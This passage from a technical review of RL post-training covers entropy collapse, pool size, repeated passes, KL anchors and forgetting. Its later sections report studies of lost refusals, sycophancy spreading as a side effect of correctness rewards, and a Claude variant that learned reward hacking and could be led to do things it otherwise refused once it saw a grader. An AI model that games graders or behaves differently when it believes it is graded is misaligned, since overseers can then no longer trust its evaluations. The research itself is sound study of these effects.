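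Cui and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to entropy and performance, and concluded that a policy trades entropy for performance and stops improving when the entropy runs out. The fit is weak evidence for that trade, because any two quantities that change quickly at first and slowly later will fit a smooth curve, whether or not a gain in one requires a loss in the other. The remedies they proposed also produced results that departed from the curve. One of them, *KL-Cov*, applies a KL penalty only to high-covariance tokens. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for the paper's code, it raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score from 45.8% to 52.2%. It also kept entropy more than ten times higher than the baseline's after the baseline had levelled off.

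Later work narrows the scope of the relation. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives an equation of the same form, but only when the fully trained policy earns a mean reward of 1 and the learning rate shrinks exponentially. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that some researchers improved performance by deliberately minimising entropy, and raises the question of whether entropy affects performance directly at all. Jin and colleagues held entropy near its starting value in one run and performance kept improving, which is also evidence against a fixed exchange rate between entropy and performance.

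Yu and colleagues compared six training objectives on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the ranking by entropy did not match the ranking by accuracy. One objective, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model reached 71.0% on a set of competition problems, up from 36.0% before training. The practitioners' report *What Broke & Why* (2026) also describes runs in which low entropy was productive, and another in which entropy did not collapse but accuracy rose and fell repeatedly.

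Entropy can fall both because a model gives fewer wrong responses and because its correct ones become less varied. In all twelve models that Yu and colleagues examined, wrong responses had higher token entropy than correct ones to the same questions, though for two models the difference was within the margin of error. Replacing wrong responses with correct ones therefore lowers average entropy even if the correct ones stay just as varied. Yu and colleagues also used a model to group correct solutions by strategy, and people audited its judgments. Every trained model they could assess had lost some variety, keeping between 84% and 99.9% of the starting model's effective number of strategies. These modest losses came after a single pass over 8,000 problems, and each run used only one random seed. On the same measure, the three-answer example keeps 86% by the time its error rate reaches 1%.

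### What a small pool adds

If every prompt had its own logits, as in the worked example, and the learning rate were 0.1, a 1,000-step run over 17,000 tasks would make about four passes and move the ratio of the two correct answers from 1.67 to 1.69. A run of the same length over 256 tasks would make 250 passes and move the ratio to about 2.8. Both runs make the same total number of updates, but the run on the small pool applies far more of them to each prompt.

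Entropy can collapse before any task repeats, so treating each task's logits as separate cannot fully explain the narrowing. Xu and colleagues used 32 prompts per step, and their model lost most of its entropy within 50 steps, after training on at most 1,600 of about 17,000 problems. Updates on some problems must therefore have narrowed the model's responses to others.

Shared weights make this possible. An update on one prompt changes the model's parameters by Δθ, and a logit on another prompt x′ then changes by approximately

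Δz(x′) ≈ ∇z(x′) · Δθ

An update on one prompt changes the policy's output on another by a large amount if the two prompts depend on the same parameters in similar ways. Updates from a varied pool partly cancel in their effect on an unrelated prompt, while updates from a few similar tasks can push its output probabilities in the same direction on every pass. Consistent with this, Jin and colleagues' runs on 616 problems ended with lower entropy than their run on the full set.

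The effect extends beyond the subject of the pool. Jin and colleagues saw entropy fall on instruction-following prompts after training only on mathematics. Shared weights must also cause this fall, because if each prompt had its own logits, a prompt that never appeared in training would keep its original probabilities.

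## What pool size and the number of passes do

A small pool may not be the cause when a run on it ends with a narrow policy, because entropy can collapse before any task repeats. To test this, researchers need to compare runs that differ in pool size or in the number of passes, and in as little else as possible.

### Shrinking the pool

Jin and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on different problem pools. Each step used 256 problems with 16 rollouts each and made one GRPO update, with no KL or entropy term.

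They chose some of the smaller pools at random. For the others, they sorted the prompts into 1,000 clusters by similarity and kept only the largest clusters, which gives a less varied pool of the same size. The 616 problems in the smallest clustered pool came from nine clusters. In the table, the mathematics columns are averages over five benchmarks, and IF-Eval is the instruction-following test.

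| Problems in the pool | Final entropy (nats) | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics pass@64 | IF-Eval pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 20.4% | 68.4% | 80.5% |
| About 17,000 (all) | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% | 72.9% |
| 10,001 clustered | 0.114 | 44.3% | 73.3% | 73.7% |
| 10,001 random | 0.118 | 44.1% | 73.5% | 71.5% |
| 5,031 clustered | 0.107 | 43.1% | 73.9% | 71.6% |
| 5,031 random | 0.100 | 43.3% | 74.8% | 72.8% |
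| 2,538 clustered | 0.087 | 43.3% | 75.1% | 73.1% |
| 2,538 random | 0.104 | 43.2% | 75.3% | 72.9% |
| 1,246 clustered | 0.086 | 44.0% | 72.0% | 71.7% |
| 1,246 random | 0.090 | 44.1% | 75.1% | 70.5% |
| 616 clustered | 0.024 | 45.1% | 69.6% | 67.8% |
| 616 random | 0.029 | 41.2% | 71.8% | 70.3% |

Cutting the pool from 17,000 problems to 1,246 lowered the final entropy by only about a quarter. Halving the smaller pool lowered it by a further 70% or so. Clustered pools ended with lower entropy than random ones at four of the five sizes, but the gap was at most 0.017 nats, so similarity between problems mattered much less than the final halving.

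Accuracy did not follow entropy, since the clustered pool of 616 gave the best average in the table and the random pool of 616 gave the worst. Pass@64 fell with both, most clearly on the benchmarks with the most questions. Compared with the full-pool model, the two small-pool models solved 10 and 37 fewer of the 500 problems in MATH500, a standard set of competition problems, and 14 and 17 fewer of the 272 in Minerva Math. AIME 2024 and 2025 have only 30 questions each, so a single question moves either score by 3.3 points. On IF-Eval, most of the loss happened even with the full pool, and the smallest pools lost another 3 to 5 points.

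The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Jin and colleagues do not report the number of passes. At 256 problems per step, one pass takes 66 steps on the full pool and 2.4 on the smallest pools, so if all the runs had the same number of steps, the smallest pools went through about 28 times as many passes. Their low entropy could then come from repetition, lack of variety, or both. Second, the entropy is measured at the last step, while the scores come from whichever checkpoint did best on AIME 2025. If a policy deteriorated late in training, the entropy column would reflect it but the scores would not.

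### Twenty passes over one pool

Chen and colleagues trained the same model for 20 passes over a fixed pool, the 7,500-problem MATH training set, with 8 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. The batches were large, so each pass took about seven steps, with eight updates per step. They used REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

Over the first five passes, the success rate on training problems and accuracy on held-out problems both rose. Training success then kept rising, from 68.7% to 77.1%, while held-out accuracy stayed at about 72%. The next table averages the results on two harder benchmarks, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math.

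| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| After 5 passes | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After 20 passes | 37.7% | 70.6% |

Over the first five passes, pass@1 rose by about 11 points and pass@256 fell by 4.5. Over the next fifteen, pass@1 rose by 0.4 points and pass@256 fell by 4.6. Pass@256 fell faster per pass during the first five, but those passes also produced nearly all of the gain in pass@1.

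### What one more success is worth

Chen and colleagues call the later training *overtraining*, by which they mean further updates on a problem that can no longer add to the chosen measure. The derivative of pass@k with respect to the success rate p is

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

This marginal value is always 1 for pass@1, so a gain in p counts equally on easy and hard problems. For pass@256, it is large only when p is close to zero.

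| Success rate p | Pass@256 | Marginal value for pass@256 | Chance of no success in 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.23 | 198 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 20 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 0.999998 | 0.0005 | 66% |
| 0.125 | 1 (to 14 decimal places) | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 34% |

Once a problem's success rate is above about 2.2%, raising it further improves pass@256 less than pass@1. A problem with one correct rollout out of eight has an observed success rate of 12.5%, where a further increase adds almost nothing to pass@256. Chen and colleagues conclude that only problems with no correct rollout can still raise pass@256.

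As stated, the conclusion is too strong, because one success in eight does not prove that p is near 0.125. A problem with p = 0.01 produces at least one success in 8% of groups, and it still has plenty to gain. Their more careful calculation starts with a uniform prior on p and averages the marginal value over the posterior after eight rollouts. The result is 8.73 after no successes and 0.27 after one, so 97% of the value still lies with the unsolved group. If many problems in the pool had success rates near 1%, a single success would be weaker evidence of saturation than under the uniform prior.

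The formula explains why most updates cannot raise pass@256, but not why they lower it. If the policy solves a problem seven times in eight, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts. The losses must therefore come from other problems that the policy rarely solved, which the updates affect because the policy uses the same weights for every problem.

### Does this training add ability?

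To test the argument, Chen and colleagues trained separate models, each updated only on problems with exactly 0, 1, 4 or 8 correct rollouts out of 8. Training on problems with no correct rollouts raised pass@256 above the starting model's on both hard benchmarks. Training on problems with more correct rollouts could produce progressively larger declines.

These runs also differ in their share of positive updates, which is larger in runs with more successes. When all eight rollouts fail, every reward is −1, so the update only pushes down wrong answers. (GRPO would skip such a group.) When all eight succeed, every update is positive. Jin and colleagues had already found that training only on negative advantages keeps entropy high. Higher pass@256 could come from that higher entropy, regardless of which problems supply the updates.

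The experiment was part of a reply to Yue and colleagues (2025). As Chen and colleagues describe it, Yue and colleagues took the fall in pass@k at large k as evidence that this kind of training adds no reasoning ability beyond the starting model's. Chen and colleagues reply that the total can fall even if the model becomes able to solve some new problems, as long as it loses more than it gains. They sampled 256 answers to each of 976 problems from OlympiadBench, Minerva Math and AIME 2025. The starting model failed on 265 of them. The trained model solved 70 of those 265 at least once after two passes, but only 38 after 20 passes. By then it also no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the starting model could solve.

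Many of these changes could be luck. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 256 will often be solved in one set of 256 attempts and missed in the next. A better sign of real change is five or more successes in one set and none in the other. If a problem's success rate stays the same and it has five successes across both sets, the chance that all five fall in one particular set is 3%. By this stricter test, the model had gained 3 problems and lost 32 by the end. If nothing had changed, the two numbers should be about equal.

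So the losses are real, and a falling total doesn't rule out gains, but the evidence for gains is weak. Three such cases among 265 problems could be coincidence. A second set of 256 attempts by the starting model would have shown how many problems change status by chance.

### Skipping saturated prompts

As training goes on, more of the pool becomes *saturated*, meaning the policy solves those problems nearly every time. In the 20-pass run, the share of problems with 7 or 8 correct rollouts out of 8 rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. A trainer can stop early or leave saturated problems out of the update. Chen and colleagues tried both, starting from a variant of REINFORCE that gives correct answers 0.3 times the weight of wrong ones. The figures are again averages over OlympiadBench and Minerva Math.

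| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| All problems, 20 passes | 38.7% | 75.8% |
| All problems, stopped after 10 passes | 37.5% | 76.6% |
| All problems, stopped after 5 passes | 36.2% | 78.4% |
| Skipping problems with 8 of 8 correct | 34.6% | 78.9% |
| Skipping 7 or more correct | 36.2% | 78.5% |
| Skipping 6 or more correct | 36.5% | 79.0% |
| Skipping 4 or more, weighting the rest by marginal value | 37.1% | 79.8% |

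The last row is the paper's own method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, which gives about two thirds of the weight to problems with no correct rollout and almost all the rest to those with one or two. It matched the starting model's pass@256 without any KL penalty, while giving up 1.6 points of pass@1. Choosing which prompts to update on can evidently prevent some of the narrowing that trainers usually rely on an anchor to prevent.

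Each method had only one run, so small differences between rows mean little. The paper reports the ordinary 20-pass result in two tables, and pass@256 on OlympiadBench is 74.6% in one and 73.7% in the other. Stopping after five passes is the simplest remedy and takes a quarter of the computation of 20 passes. Skipping saves less computation than it seems to, because the policy still has to attempt a problem eight times to determine whether it should be skipped.

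### One problem, over a million attempts

Wang and colleagues used a pool of just one problem. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model from the same family as the one in the previous experiments, with 1,024 rollouts per step. They also added an entropy bonus with the same coefficient as the KL penalty (0.001).

The problem is to find the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.70, but the answer key has 12.8. The untrained model usually got the method right, and it answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%.

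Training on this one problem raised accuracy on MATH500 from 36.0% to about 74%, while training on the 7,500-problem MATH set raised it to 75.4%. The choice of problem was not critical. Wang and colleagues trained on each of fourteen problems separately, and twelve gave a best score between 64.0% and 74.4%. The model almost never earned a reward on the other two, because one had a wrong answer key and the other was too hard, but training on them still gave best scores of 54.0% and 45.0%, respectively.

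Accuracy on the sail problem reached its ceiling before step 100, but average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. When a geometry problem was used instead, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues call this continued improvement *post-saturation generalization*. In a comparison run on 1,209 problems, test scores had stopped improving by about step 1,000, although training accuracy was still below its ceiling at step 2,000.

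After about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million rollouts, the responses to the sail problem mixed the correct working with meaningless text in several languages. The same happened with the geometry problem after about 1,800 steps. Responses to test problems stayed readable, and at step 1,860 the model trained on the sail problem still scored 74% on MATH500.

The objective suggests an explanation for the gibberish. Once every rollout is correct, the reward has no further effect. What remains, apart from weight decay, is the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, at equal strength. For each token, these two terms together favour the distribution that minimises

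KL(π ‖ π_ref) − H(π) = 2 Σ π ln π − Σ π ln π_ref

The minimum is at π proportional to the square root of π_ref, which is the reference model sampled at temperature 2. Suppose the reference gives one token a probability of 0.98 and spreads the other 0.02 evenly over 100,000 tokens. At temperature 2, those 100,000 tokens have a combined probability of 0.98. The checker grades only the final answer, so the policy can move some way towards this distribution and still receive the reward. The two terms apply only to rollouts of the training problem, which fits the finding that other responses stayed readable.

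Without the entropy bonus, test scores in the same experiments barely improved after step 150, and entropy on the training problem rose at about the time the text began to deteriorate. The KL penalty had no visible effect on accuracy. The best MATH500 score was 71.4% with only the policy-gradient term and weight decay, 70.8% with the KL penalty added, and 74.8% with the entropy bonus added as well.

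### Repeating a prompt and repeating a text

Supervised fine-tuning is far more prone to memorisation than reinforcement learning because it trains the model to reproduce the same example responses on every pass. In reinforcement learning, a second pass reuses only the prompts, and the policy generates new responses.

A model can memorise much more information from a fixed response than from pass-or-fail results. A fixed response of 500 tokens, with an average surprise of 0.5 nats per token, contains 250 nats. A pass-or-fail result contains at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, so a group of eight results contains at most about 5.5 nats.

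Repeated passes also affect supervised and reinforcement learning differently. Suppose a set of example responses uses one solution five times for every three uses of another. Supervised training on these examples settles at a ratio of 5 to 3, or 1.67, no matter how many passes it makes, because that ratio gives the examples their highest average log probability. A pass-or-fail reward sets no target ratio, so the ratio keeps widening for as long as the policy makes mistakes. Too many supervised passes mainly make the model memorise texts, while too many reinforcement-learning passes can make it lose alternative solutions, even though it generates new texts each time.

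In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested how often a trainer can safely reuse a problem. They fixed the total number of problem uses and varied how many times each problem came up. With a total of 50,000 uses, for example, 25 repeats would mean a pool of 2,000 problems, and 100 repeats a pool of 500. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and a KL coefficient of 0.001, kept the mix of difficulty the same in every pool, and always ordered the problems from easy to hard.

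The error rate on 500 held-out mathematics problems did not get significantly worse up to 25 repeats, but there were clear signs of overfitting at 100. This is the best-controlled test of repetition among these studies, because every run had the same amount of training. But the error rate measures only single attempts, so it would not have shown the kind of loss that Chen and colleagues found in pass@256.

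### Why the results differ

*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* reports a much worse result from an agent run. Performance on a pool of 363 tasks declined from the second pass on, even though the objective included a KL term with a coefficient of 0.001.

| Run | Repetition | KL or entropy term | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Pool cut to 616 problems, passes not given | None | Accuracy mixed, pass@64 lower |
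| Chen and colleagues | 20 passes over 7,500 problems | None | Pass@1 nearly flat after 5 passes, pass@256 lower |
| Wang and colleagues | One problem, up to 2,000 steps | KL 0.001, entropy bonus 0.001 | Accuracy higher |
| Tan and colleagues | Up to 100 repeats | KL 0.001 | Accuracy unharmed at 25 repeats, worse at 100 |
| 363-task agent run | Three passes | KL 0.001 | Worse from the second pass |

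Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Repetition did little harm to single-attempt accuracy in either the 20-pass run or the 25-repeat run. The damage appears in pass@k, which Tan and colleagues did not report. Jin and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also reported their best checkpoints, which hides any later decline.

How far a pass moves the policy also depends on the learning rate and on how many updates the pass contains. Jin's, Chen's and Tan's teams all used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so the learning rate cannot explain the differences between their runs. But a pass over 7,500 problems took Chen's team nearly 60 updates, while a pass over 616 problems took Jin's team two or three. A trainer who reuses a safe number of passes from another setup may therefore do a very different amount of training.

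The effect of repeated training also depends on what the model can already solve. The policy could nearly solve the sail problem at the start, so after 100 steps there was little left to learn from it and the reward put little pressure on the policy to change. A pool of several hundred problems usually includes some that the policy can't solve reliably. It can keep raising its reward on those by memorising final answers, which may be why 100 repeats of a whole pool harmed test scores more than a million attempts at one easy problem. The starting model also limits the gains. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on the sail problem raised average accuracy only from 17.5% to 19.0%, and training on 1,209 problems raised it only to 19.8%.

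Long episodes probably make repetition riskier for agents. A mathematics rollout is one solution, but an agent's rollout can contain dozens of commands and their results, all with the same advantage. If an episode succeeds, the update also reinforces its pointless or accidental commands. With only a few hundred tasks, the same accidents can come up again on the next pass. This is a conjecture, since no experiment here isolates the effect. None of the mathematics studies varied pool size and KL strength together, so they don't show whether a stronger penalty would have made repetition safer.

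The results also call for caution because three of the four mathematics studies used Qwen2.5-Math, a model family that improves even when the reward is spurious. When Wang and colleagues replaced the answer to the sail problem with 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes produces, accuracy on MATH500 still rose from 36.0% to 57.0%. With only the entropy bonus and no reward, it reached 63.4%. A control run with every training term switched off scored 39.8%, so only a few points of these gains can be noise. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to format, since the untrained model often fails to present its answer as the checker expects. The problem is not confined to Qwen, since they saw similar gains without a reward in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

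The apparent gain from training depends heavily on the answer checker. Jin and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 43.8% on MATH500, Wang and colleagues at 51.0%, and Chen and colleagues at 64.5%. After GRPO training on different pools, their models scored 78.1%, 78.6% and 77.5%, for apparent gains of 34, 28 and 13 points. The sampling settings differed, and Chen and colleagues also accepted a correct answer in any box in the response, which raised the untrained model's score on every benchmark. If a single problem can teach a model to put its answer in the right place, a small pool can match a large one on these tests without teaching as much mathematics.

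## What changes outside the trained tasks

The experiments on pool size mostly tested models on mathematics, the subject they had trained on. But the first premise behind the KL anchor is that a model's distance from the reference model on the trained tasks predicts how much ability it loses on other tasks.

Measuring forgetting directly would require testing the trained policy on everything the starting model could do, which nobody can list in full. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) claim in *RL's Razor* that the KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured on the new task alone, predicts how much the model forgets.

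### Two ways to learn the same task

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model, to answer mathematics questions, answer chemistry questions and use software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, to pick up a can in a simulator. For each task, they trained some models by reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward and others by supervised fine-tuning on correct examples. Among those examples, DeepSeek R1 supplied the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o the chemistry answers.

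To measure forgetting, the researchers tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. They tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers. Cautious training causes little forgetting but also little learning, so they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting.

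With reinforcement learning, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy but lowered the old scores substantially. The effect was strongest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a sharp drop in the old scores. The researchers also compared how models with similar accuracy on the new task represented random Wikipedia paragraphs internally. On a scale where 1 means the same arrangement as in the starting model, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the fine-tuned one 0.56.

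None of the language-model or robot runs used a KL penalty, so the comparison doesn't show that an anchor works. If anything, it makes an anchor look less necessary, because the policies forgot so little without one. But the language models made only one pass over their prompts during reinforcement learning.

### One curve for both methods

Shenfeld and colleagues built a small substitute, ParityMNIST, because hundreds of reinforcement-learning runs on a language model would have cost too much. A three-layer network takes an image of a handwritten digit as input and must name any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, so the policy has a choice, as it does in a mathematics problem with several valid solutions.

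The network first learned both this task and clothing recognition, from 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing. The researchers then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. Reinforcement learning rewarded any digit of the right parity. One supervised version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while another used both 0 and 4 as labels for even digits and both 1 and 5 for odd ones. Each method produced about 500 results, counting checkpoints saved during training.

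The methods traded off learning and forgetting differently, but all the results fell along one curve when forgetting was plotted against KL divergence. The researchers also tried other measures of change.

| Change from the starting model | Share of the variation in forgetting explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL(starting ‖ trained) | 0.96 |
| KL(trained ‖ starting), the direction an anchor uses | 0.93 |
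| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Weights, scaled by their importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Internal activations | 0.55 |
| Weights, summed absolute change | 0.34 |

The R² of 0.96 that Lambert quotes comes from a tiny image classifier. The same kind of fit gave 0.71 for the language models, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

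Both directions of KL predicted forgetting well in the small experiment, but they can give very different values when outputs narrow. In the earlier example of two correct answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, losing the rarer one raises the KL that trainers penalise to only 0.105 nats. The other direction, which is the better predictor of forgetting, reaches 1.06 nats when that answer's probability falls to one in a million, and it keeps growing as the answer gets rarer.

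Even a tight correlation could have another cause. To test this, the researchers calculated the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the least movement from the starting model. They did this by removing the wrong digits from the starting model's own predictions and rescaling the rest. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Another network, trained with supervision on the outputs of a reinforcement-learned policy, matched that policy's trade-off. The training method evidently mattered less than the distribution it led to.

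The experiment with chosen labels is the best evidence that distance helps cause forgetting, because the researchers changed distance deliberately and forgetting changed with it. But the experiment used a network with only ten possible outputs, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't explain the mechanism and don't know whether the relation holds in the largest models.

The fits are also hard to use for setting β because they combine both methods, and supervised fine-tuning supplied most of the large distances. Two reinforcement-learning runs with different penalties may both fall at the low end of the curve, where there is little forgetting to explain. A high R² over the whole curve does not show that KL would correctly rank those two runs by forgetting.

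### Why sampling from the policy keeps it close

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two obvious ways. It trains on the policy's own responses, and it pushes down the wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these by training on the chemistry task with four methods:

| | No wrong examples | Wrong examples |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from the current policy | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
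| Responses from elsewhere | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce gives correct responses a weight of 1 and ignores the rest, while SimPO trains the model to prefer a correct response to a wrong one that another model wrote. The two methods in the top row behaved alike and reached a given accuracy with much less movement than those in the bottom row. Shenfeld and colleagues took this as evidence against Lai and colleagues (2025), who had attributed the lower forgetting to negative examples.

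The top row is a weaker test than it appears because the softmax centres the rewards, so 1–0 Reinforce also lowers the probability of wrong answers on average, even though it never explicitly trains on one. The comparison shows that wrong examples from another model don't prevent forgetting, but it doesn't show how much the policy gains from suppressing its own mistakes.

The argument that the policy's own samples keep it close has three steps. For the prompt used earlier, the policy gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3 and a wrong one with probability 0.2.

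1. The policy samples responses. If there is also a third correct answer with a probability of one in a million, it will almost certainly not appear.
2. The checker rejects the wrong responses. Among those that remain, the two correct answers have shares of 0.625 and 0.375.
3. The update moves the policy towards those shares, and the process starts again from the new policy.

The distribution in step 2 is the closest to the starting policy of all those that contain only correct answers. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats. A policy that always gave the first answer would be 0.69 nats away. Supervised training on examples of the one-in-a-million answer would move the model toward a policy 13.8 nats away, and the checker would score all three policies the same.

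From this, Shenfeld and colleagues derive a theorem that policy gradient ends at the closest policy that always succeeds. Their proof assumes that each update matches the reweighted answers completely, which keeps the two correct answers at their original ratio of 1.67. Ordinary gradient steps don't match them completely, so the ratio can change. In the worked example, it had reached 9.5 when the error rate fell to 0.001, and the policy was then 0.42 nats from the start, nearly twice the minimum.

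The paper extends the theorem to imperfect updates whose total error is finite, but this extension does not hold. If the first update produces shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the ratio stays at 9 even if every later update is perfect, because perfect updates never restore a ratio that an earlier update changed. The paper acknowledges that real neural networks may not satisfy the geometric conditions for exact convergence.

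Training a policy on its own samples plausibly keeps it away from answers that the starting model almost never gives, but the policy does not reach the solution nearest to the starting model. Its distance beyond that solution grows with further updates on the same prompt, and a small pool repeats each prompt more often.

### Safety after fine-tuning on mathematics

Losing the habit of refusing dangerous requests may be worse than losing some general knowledge. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) tested for this loss of refusals in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and a Mistral model, to behave safely. They then fine-tuned each one on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without any penalty for moving away from the safe model.

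The runs used three learning rates and one or two passes over the training data. Some trained all the weights, and others used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Both safety and helpfulness fell as the KL divergence from the safe model grew. At around 0.3 nats per token, helpfulness nearly collapsed in all the models.

In the safety study, the larger models lost less at a given KL distance. This qualifies the idea of a single forgetting law, because models of different sizes can move equally far and lose different amounts. Shenfeld and colleagues found no such advantage when they fine-tuned models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on chemistry, but they plotted old-task scores against new-task accuracy rather than KL. Both results can be true if larger models lose less per nat of KL but move further to learn the same task. The two teams also measured different abilities, which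 may instead explain the disagreement.

A safety limit of 0.3 nats per token is too high for a trainer who wants to preserve variety. It allows a KL divergence of 60 nats over a 200-token answer. The collapse from sixteen equally likely answers to one added less than 0.003 nats per token over 1,000 tokens, so a policy can lose nearly all its variety at a hundredth of the per-token divergence at which helpfulness declined.

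Sabbaghi and colleagues also supply some theory that clarifies what distance can guarantee. They consider every policy within an average KL divergence ρ of the safe model and ask how low its expected reward could go. For small ρ, the answer is approximately

mean reward − √(2ρ × variance of the reward)

Suppose the safe model refuses 95% of harmful requests. A policy within 0.01 nats of KL divergence from it on those requests must still refuse at least about 92% of them, and one within 0.1 nats at least about 83%. At 3 nats, the policy could refuse none. A policy that diverges by 0.3 nats per token reaches 3 nats after ten tokens.

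This guarantee covers only the prompts over which the KL divergence was averaged. No theorem extends it from mathematics problems to harmful requests, which is the argument for adding a penalty on prompts outside the pool.

The formula also suggests that a starting model with more consistent rewards should be harder to damage. Sabbaghi and colleagues changed GRPO to give more weight to low-reward responses. After further fine-tuning on programming, a model trained this way had 22% higher accuracy on the MATH benchmark than one trained with ordinary GRPO.

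### Traits that rise with the reward

KL divergence doesn't show in which way a policy has changed, so other researchers track particular traits through training and study what makes them more common.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less frequent. The paper, written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, argues that current explanations of why misaligned traits spread are mostly qualitative, and that measuring these pressures would let people test the explanations and address the cause. It reports empirical verification of the framework across several reinforcement-learning pipelines.

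A separate framework makes the arithmetic of such a split easy to see. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, start with a score s for how strongly a response shows some trait, and a weight ω, which is the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. They show that the change in the average trait is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + average of ω Δs

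This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait changes from one generation to the next. The first term, *selection*, is positive if responses with more of the trait became more likely. The second, *transmission*, measures changes in the score of the same response. It is zero for any trait that depends only on the text, such as flattery, because the same sentence is equally flattering whichever version of the model produced it. It can matter for traits measured from a model's internal activations, because training can change how the model represents them.

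Suppose half of a policy's responses are correct, and 60% of the correct responses and 20% of the wrong ones agree with a suggestion from the user, so 40% agree overall. If training removes the wrong responses and doubles the probability of each correct one, agreement rises to 60%, even though training did not reward agreement. The selection term, 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, accounts for the whole change.

The new policy is also the closest to the starting policy among those that always answer correctly, with a KL divergence of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. The shift in agreement happened even at this minimum distance, so a KL anchor could prevent it only by also limiting the improvement in accuracy.

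Soubki and colleagues tested whether this happens in a language model by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and 8 responses per question.

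The test used 512 questions, each with two different wrong suggestions, and measured how often changing the suggestion moved the model's answer towards the new one. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. The selection term, estimated from the probabilities before and after each update, closely matched the measured rise in this rate over three runs per setting.

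The test questions resembled the training questions, so the experiment doesn't show that the habit would spread to other subjects, such as medical advice. Findings about traits also don't always carry over between models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI of whether reinforcement learning makes models care about pleasing the grader. The effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after that training.

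### What an average hides

All these measures are averages over prompts, and a serious change can be confined to a few of those prompts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, in August 2026 Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find, where tasks were malformed and cheating was rewarded. The model learned to cheat, but it did no worse than the ordinary version on alignment tests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it in the prompt that its work would be graded, and made a grader clearly visible, they could get it to do the things it otherwise refused.

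Average KL divergence can be small even when behaviour has changed a lot in rare cases. If one prompt in a thousand mentions a grader, and the policy has moved 7 nats on those prompts and nowhere else, the average divergence is 0.007 nats. The same can happen across responses to a single prompt. If the starting model complies with a dangerous request once in a million attempts and the trained policy complies once in a hundred, compliance has become 10,000 times as common, at a KL divergence of 0.08 nats.

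Astral Codex Ten contrasts the Anthropic result with earlier work by Owain Evans and others, who trained a model to write insecure code and found that it gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. The effects of narrow training can stay within one kind of situation or spread well beyond it. Neither account includes a KL measurement, so they don't refute the relation that Shenfeld and colleagues found, but they make it less plausible that a single measurement on the trained tasks could distinguish the two outcomes.

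Benchmark averages can hide losses too, as in the two runs by Jin and colleagues where the average instruction-following score rose while pass@64 fell.

### From one pass to many

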